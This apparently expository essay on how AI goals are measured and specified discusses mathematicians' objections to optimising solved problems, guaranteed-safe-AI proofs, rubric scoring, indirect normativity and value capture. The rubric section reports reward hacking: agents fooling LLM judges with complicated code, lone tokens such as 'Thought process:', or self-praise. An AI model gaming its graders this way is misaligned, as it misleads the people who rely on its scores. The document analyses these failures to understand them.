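In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists objected to this use of open problems in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. That statistical regularity depended on how people solved problems. An AI model can reach the answer by another route, so the regularity may break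 down, as the Bank of England's equation did.

Optimising the measure might also harm what it leaves out, because open problems are a limited resource. Mathematicians set them partly to train students and to find new methods through failed attempts, and a problem becomes much less useful for this once somebody publishes the answer. According to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), researchers have begun to leave conjectures out of their papers so that AI companies can't collect them, and some publish early so that a model doesn't get the result first. Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, argued in an October lecture at Caltech that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone is now actively harmful", as The Indian Express reports.

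Other mathematicians are less worried. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. An AI proof may also take many people to interpret, which he doesn't think is necessarily bad.

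There isn't enough evidence yet to settle this. Thousands of people signed the declaration, but signatures don't measure how common a view is, and the medallist Tim Gowers published his reasons for not signing. Mathematicians have also had only weeks to study proofs that may take years to understand. The objection is strongest against measuring only solved problems. A university that also rewarded good explanations would have less reason to neglect them, though it would then need a way to score them.

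### Proving that an AI system is safe

Instead of measuring everything people want, one could specify only what an AI system must not do and ask for a proof that it won't do it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their scheme has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
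- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may only put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

For a system that manages an electricity grid, the world model might describe how power flows through the lines when demand changes. The specification might require the chance of overloading a line in any year to be below one in a million. The operators could then optimise the system for low costs, because no saving would justify exceeding that limit. Deducting points for harm doesn't give the same protection, since a large enough gain can outweigh the deduction.

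Safety may also be easier to specify than a complete goal, because the specification only has to exclude unacceptable outcomes, not rank the acceptable ones. The world model can also be inexact, as long as its errors are on the cautious side. If it overstates how easily lines overload, the proof still holds for the real grid, just as an upper bound kept AlphaEvolve from getting an impossible score. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a simpler backup if events contradict the model.

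The main objection is that a proof applies to a model, which may not match the real world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proving a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything dangerous would require a model of what every sequence can do in a human body, and biologists have nothing close to that. In a separate October lecture at UCLA, Tao raised a similar concern about power grids, air traffic control and drug development. An AI system could find a solution that works in the mathematical model by exploiting a gap in it, according to ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*.

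Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total chance of disaster could then be as high as about 1%. Reducing that figure noticeably would require a better model, because a stronger proof would only lower the one-in-a-million part.

Since 2024, progress has been fastest on proofs. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its Claude model had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Neither result required a model of the physical world.

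Translating what people mean into a specification is still difficult. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result covers the worst cases, and people resolve most ambiguities without trouble. But safety requirements are usually vaguer than mathematics, so it would be surprising if a program could guarantee a correct translation of them. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects people to keep checking whether formal statements capture what was intended, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

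### Scoring with a rubric

For most open-ended work, such as explaining a proof well, nobody can write a specification that a program could check. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target for optimisation than verification, though he expects AI tools to improve at it considerably.

Developers often handle such tasks with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. The addition is exact, but the total can still be wrong because the model can misjudge the answer. Suppose a rubric for explaining a proof gives 3 points for stating the theorem in plain words, 4 for identifying the main new idea and 3 for crediting earlier work. An explanation that meets the other two criteria but confidently identifies the wrong idea should score 6. If the model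 doesn't notice the mistake, the explanation scores 10.

The best argument for rubrics is that several narrow questions are easier to answer than one broad one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions and got better results from rubrics than from a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. The access-policy experiment also gives some support, since its AI judge did no harm and only had to identify which features an explanation cited.

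A rubric can still omit things that matter, and an optimiser may then sacrifice them. The optimiser can also learn to fool the judge. Researchers at Meta saw this while developing Gaia2, a test of AI assistants that work with simulated email, calendars and other apps. A program checks exact details, such as who receives an email, and a language model judges whether free text has the right content. When the researchers trained an agent against an early version of this verifier, the agent began to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which led the judge to accept actions it should have rejected. The researchers then added a check on the style of the messages.

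Judges can fail on much simpler inputs. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that some language models often marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues reported that their model learned to raise its score by praising the user's question and then its own answer. They added criteria to penalise this.

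These repairs resemble adding clauses to the specification of a sorting program, except that a sound verifier enforces each new clause on every input, whereas a judge may misapply the new criterion too. An optimiser trained out of open self-praise may find a subtler way to raise the judge's score.

At a Stanford symposium in 2026, Tao suggested a different test of whether mathematicians have absorbed a proof. He said the right measure is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". The audience can choose questions after hearing the talk, so a speaker can't prepare for a fixed list. But the test relies on the audience's judgement, and mathematicians couldn't apply it thousands of times a day to train a model.

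### Defining the goal by a procedure

An audience can also run out of time or fail to think of the right question. In a 2012 blog post, *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that avoids these limits. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to work out what is good, instead of specifying it directly. Christiano's definition works roughly as follows.

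1. Collect detailed recordings of one person's brain or behaviour, and use simple programs that reproduce the recordings as a mathematical model of that person.
2. Describe a virtual environment in which the modelled person has as much time as they need and an immensely powerful computer.
3. Let the modelled person think, run experiments and perhaps consult simulated colleagues, until they produce a function that scores outcomes.
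4. Define the AI system's goal as maximising that function.

Nobody has to carry out the procedure. The function would be well defined before anyone knew what it was, just as the trillion-trillionth digit of π has an exact value even if nobody has calculated it. The AI system would have to reason about what the modelled person would conclude.

The proposal is attractive because nobody needs to list what matters. If the first list of values would omit beauty or privacy, the modelled person has time to notice. Every other approach so far can include a feature in the measure only after the designers have thought of it. Christiano later added that he doesn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, but that every earlier precise goal he knew of would have terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restriction.

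The definition may pick out the wrong thing. A simple program could match all the recordings but behave unlike the person in the virtual environment. Christiano himself suggested in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that some simple programs might contain intelligent beings who deliberately match the recordings to influence the final answer. Even an accurate copy of the person might become deranged after thinking alone for a million years, or reach conclusions that a different person would reject.

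The function also takes far too much computation to evaluate, so the AI system has to act on an estimate. Like KataGo's estimate of who would win, this one could be badly wrong in places, but unlike in Go, there would be no final count to correct it against. An agent that reasoned well about its own uncertainty would distrust estimates that looked too good, which reduces the problem. The proposal's safety would then depend on how well the agent reasons, no matter how exact the definition is.

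Tamsin Leake's QACI proposal (2023) is an attempt to make the procedure more concrete. It uses the answer a person would have written if a particular file on their computer had contained a different question. This avoids building a model from brain recordings, but it requires a mathematical description of the universe and a way to locate the file within it.

### Adopting the measure as the goal

The gap between a goal and its measure is much easier to remove by changing the goal. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this can happen by accident. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical, version of them, and starts making decisions based on that version instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the number of steps.

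This person now defines success by their step count, so by their own standard the count can't diverge from the goal. If walking injures their knee, they may see the injury mainly as a threat to the count. They are worse off by the standard they started with, but they are less likely to notice because they no longer use it.

Nguyen does not object to clear scores in games. A player takes on the goal of winning for an hour and then drops it, and the designer chose the scoring system to make that hour worthwhile. An institution usually chooses a measure because it needs numbers that people in different places can collect in the same way and add together. The measure therefore leaves out whatever requires local knowledge or varies from person to person. This may include what made the activity valuable to a particular person, who can't drop the measure after an hour as a player can.

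Mathematics would be vulnerable to value capture if young researchers came to care mainly about how many open problems they had solved. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes theorems and proofs as the "countable part" of mathematics and argues that the field's real product is human understanding. If mathematicians made the countable part their goal, they could report extraordinary progress in October 2026 without anyone having understood the results.

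Sometimes, though, an institution is right to settle a goal by convention. In an election, the count of valid votes determines who won, rather than estimating some deeper fact about it. Some people mature at 16 and others at 25, but a fixed age of adulthood lets everyone know whether they are legally adults and prevents officials from favouring people they like. A clear, public answer is part of what people want in both cases, and a more sensitive judgement would not provide one.

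However, the convention defines only a status. It makes an 18-year-old a legal adult but not a mature one, and winning an election doesn't make someone a good president. People can therefore accept the result and still criticise the rule that produced it. This suggests that we can tell a useful convention from value capture by asking whether the people who use the measure would still change it if the results were bad. Voters who replace an electoral system still have a goal beyond the count, while the owner of the fitness tracker no longer has one beyond the tracker's numbers.

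### Progress follows what can be checked

Even if nobody deliberately changes the goal, AI development may shift effort towards work that is easy to score. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025): the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check a solution quickly, they can check many at once, the results closely track quality, and they can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly argued in *Verifiability* (2025) that traditional software automates what people can specify, while AI automates what they can verify.

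The results in mathematics fit this claim well, but they don't show that checkable tasks are the valuable ones. Wei's condition that the check should track quality already assumes a good measure. If Wei and Karpathy are right, AI will produce correct proofs faster than good explanations of them, and the gap will grow unless somebody finds a better way to score explanations. Tao expects the difficulty to move to evaluating ideas as they become easier to generate. He says people can now generate thousands of theories for a scientific problem, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*.

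Optimisation may still work on tasks that no program can check. OpenAI used general methods to build a model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs written in ordinary language. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can handle tasks that are hard to verify. This is an investor's account, however, and experts can agree fairly reliably on whether an olympiad proof is correct, which is much easier than judging whether a new research programme is worthwhile.

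For some scientific ideas, even an honest and accurate check gives the wrong answer for a long time. In *Terence Tao*, Patel discusses Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but assumed that the planets move in perfect circles. His model was less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one. Kepler later made the Sun-centred model far more accurate by replacing the circles with ellipses. Until then, an optimiser rewarded for accurate predictions would have kept improving Ptolemy's model.
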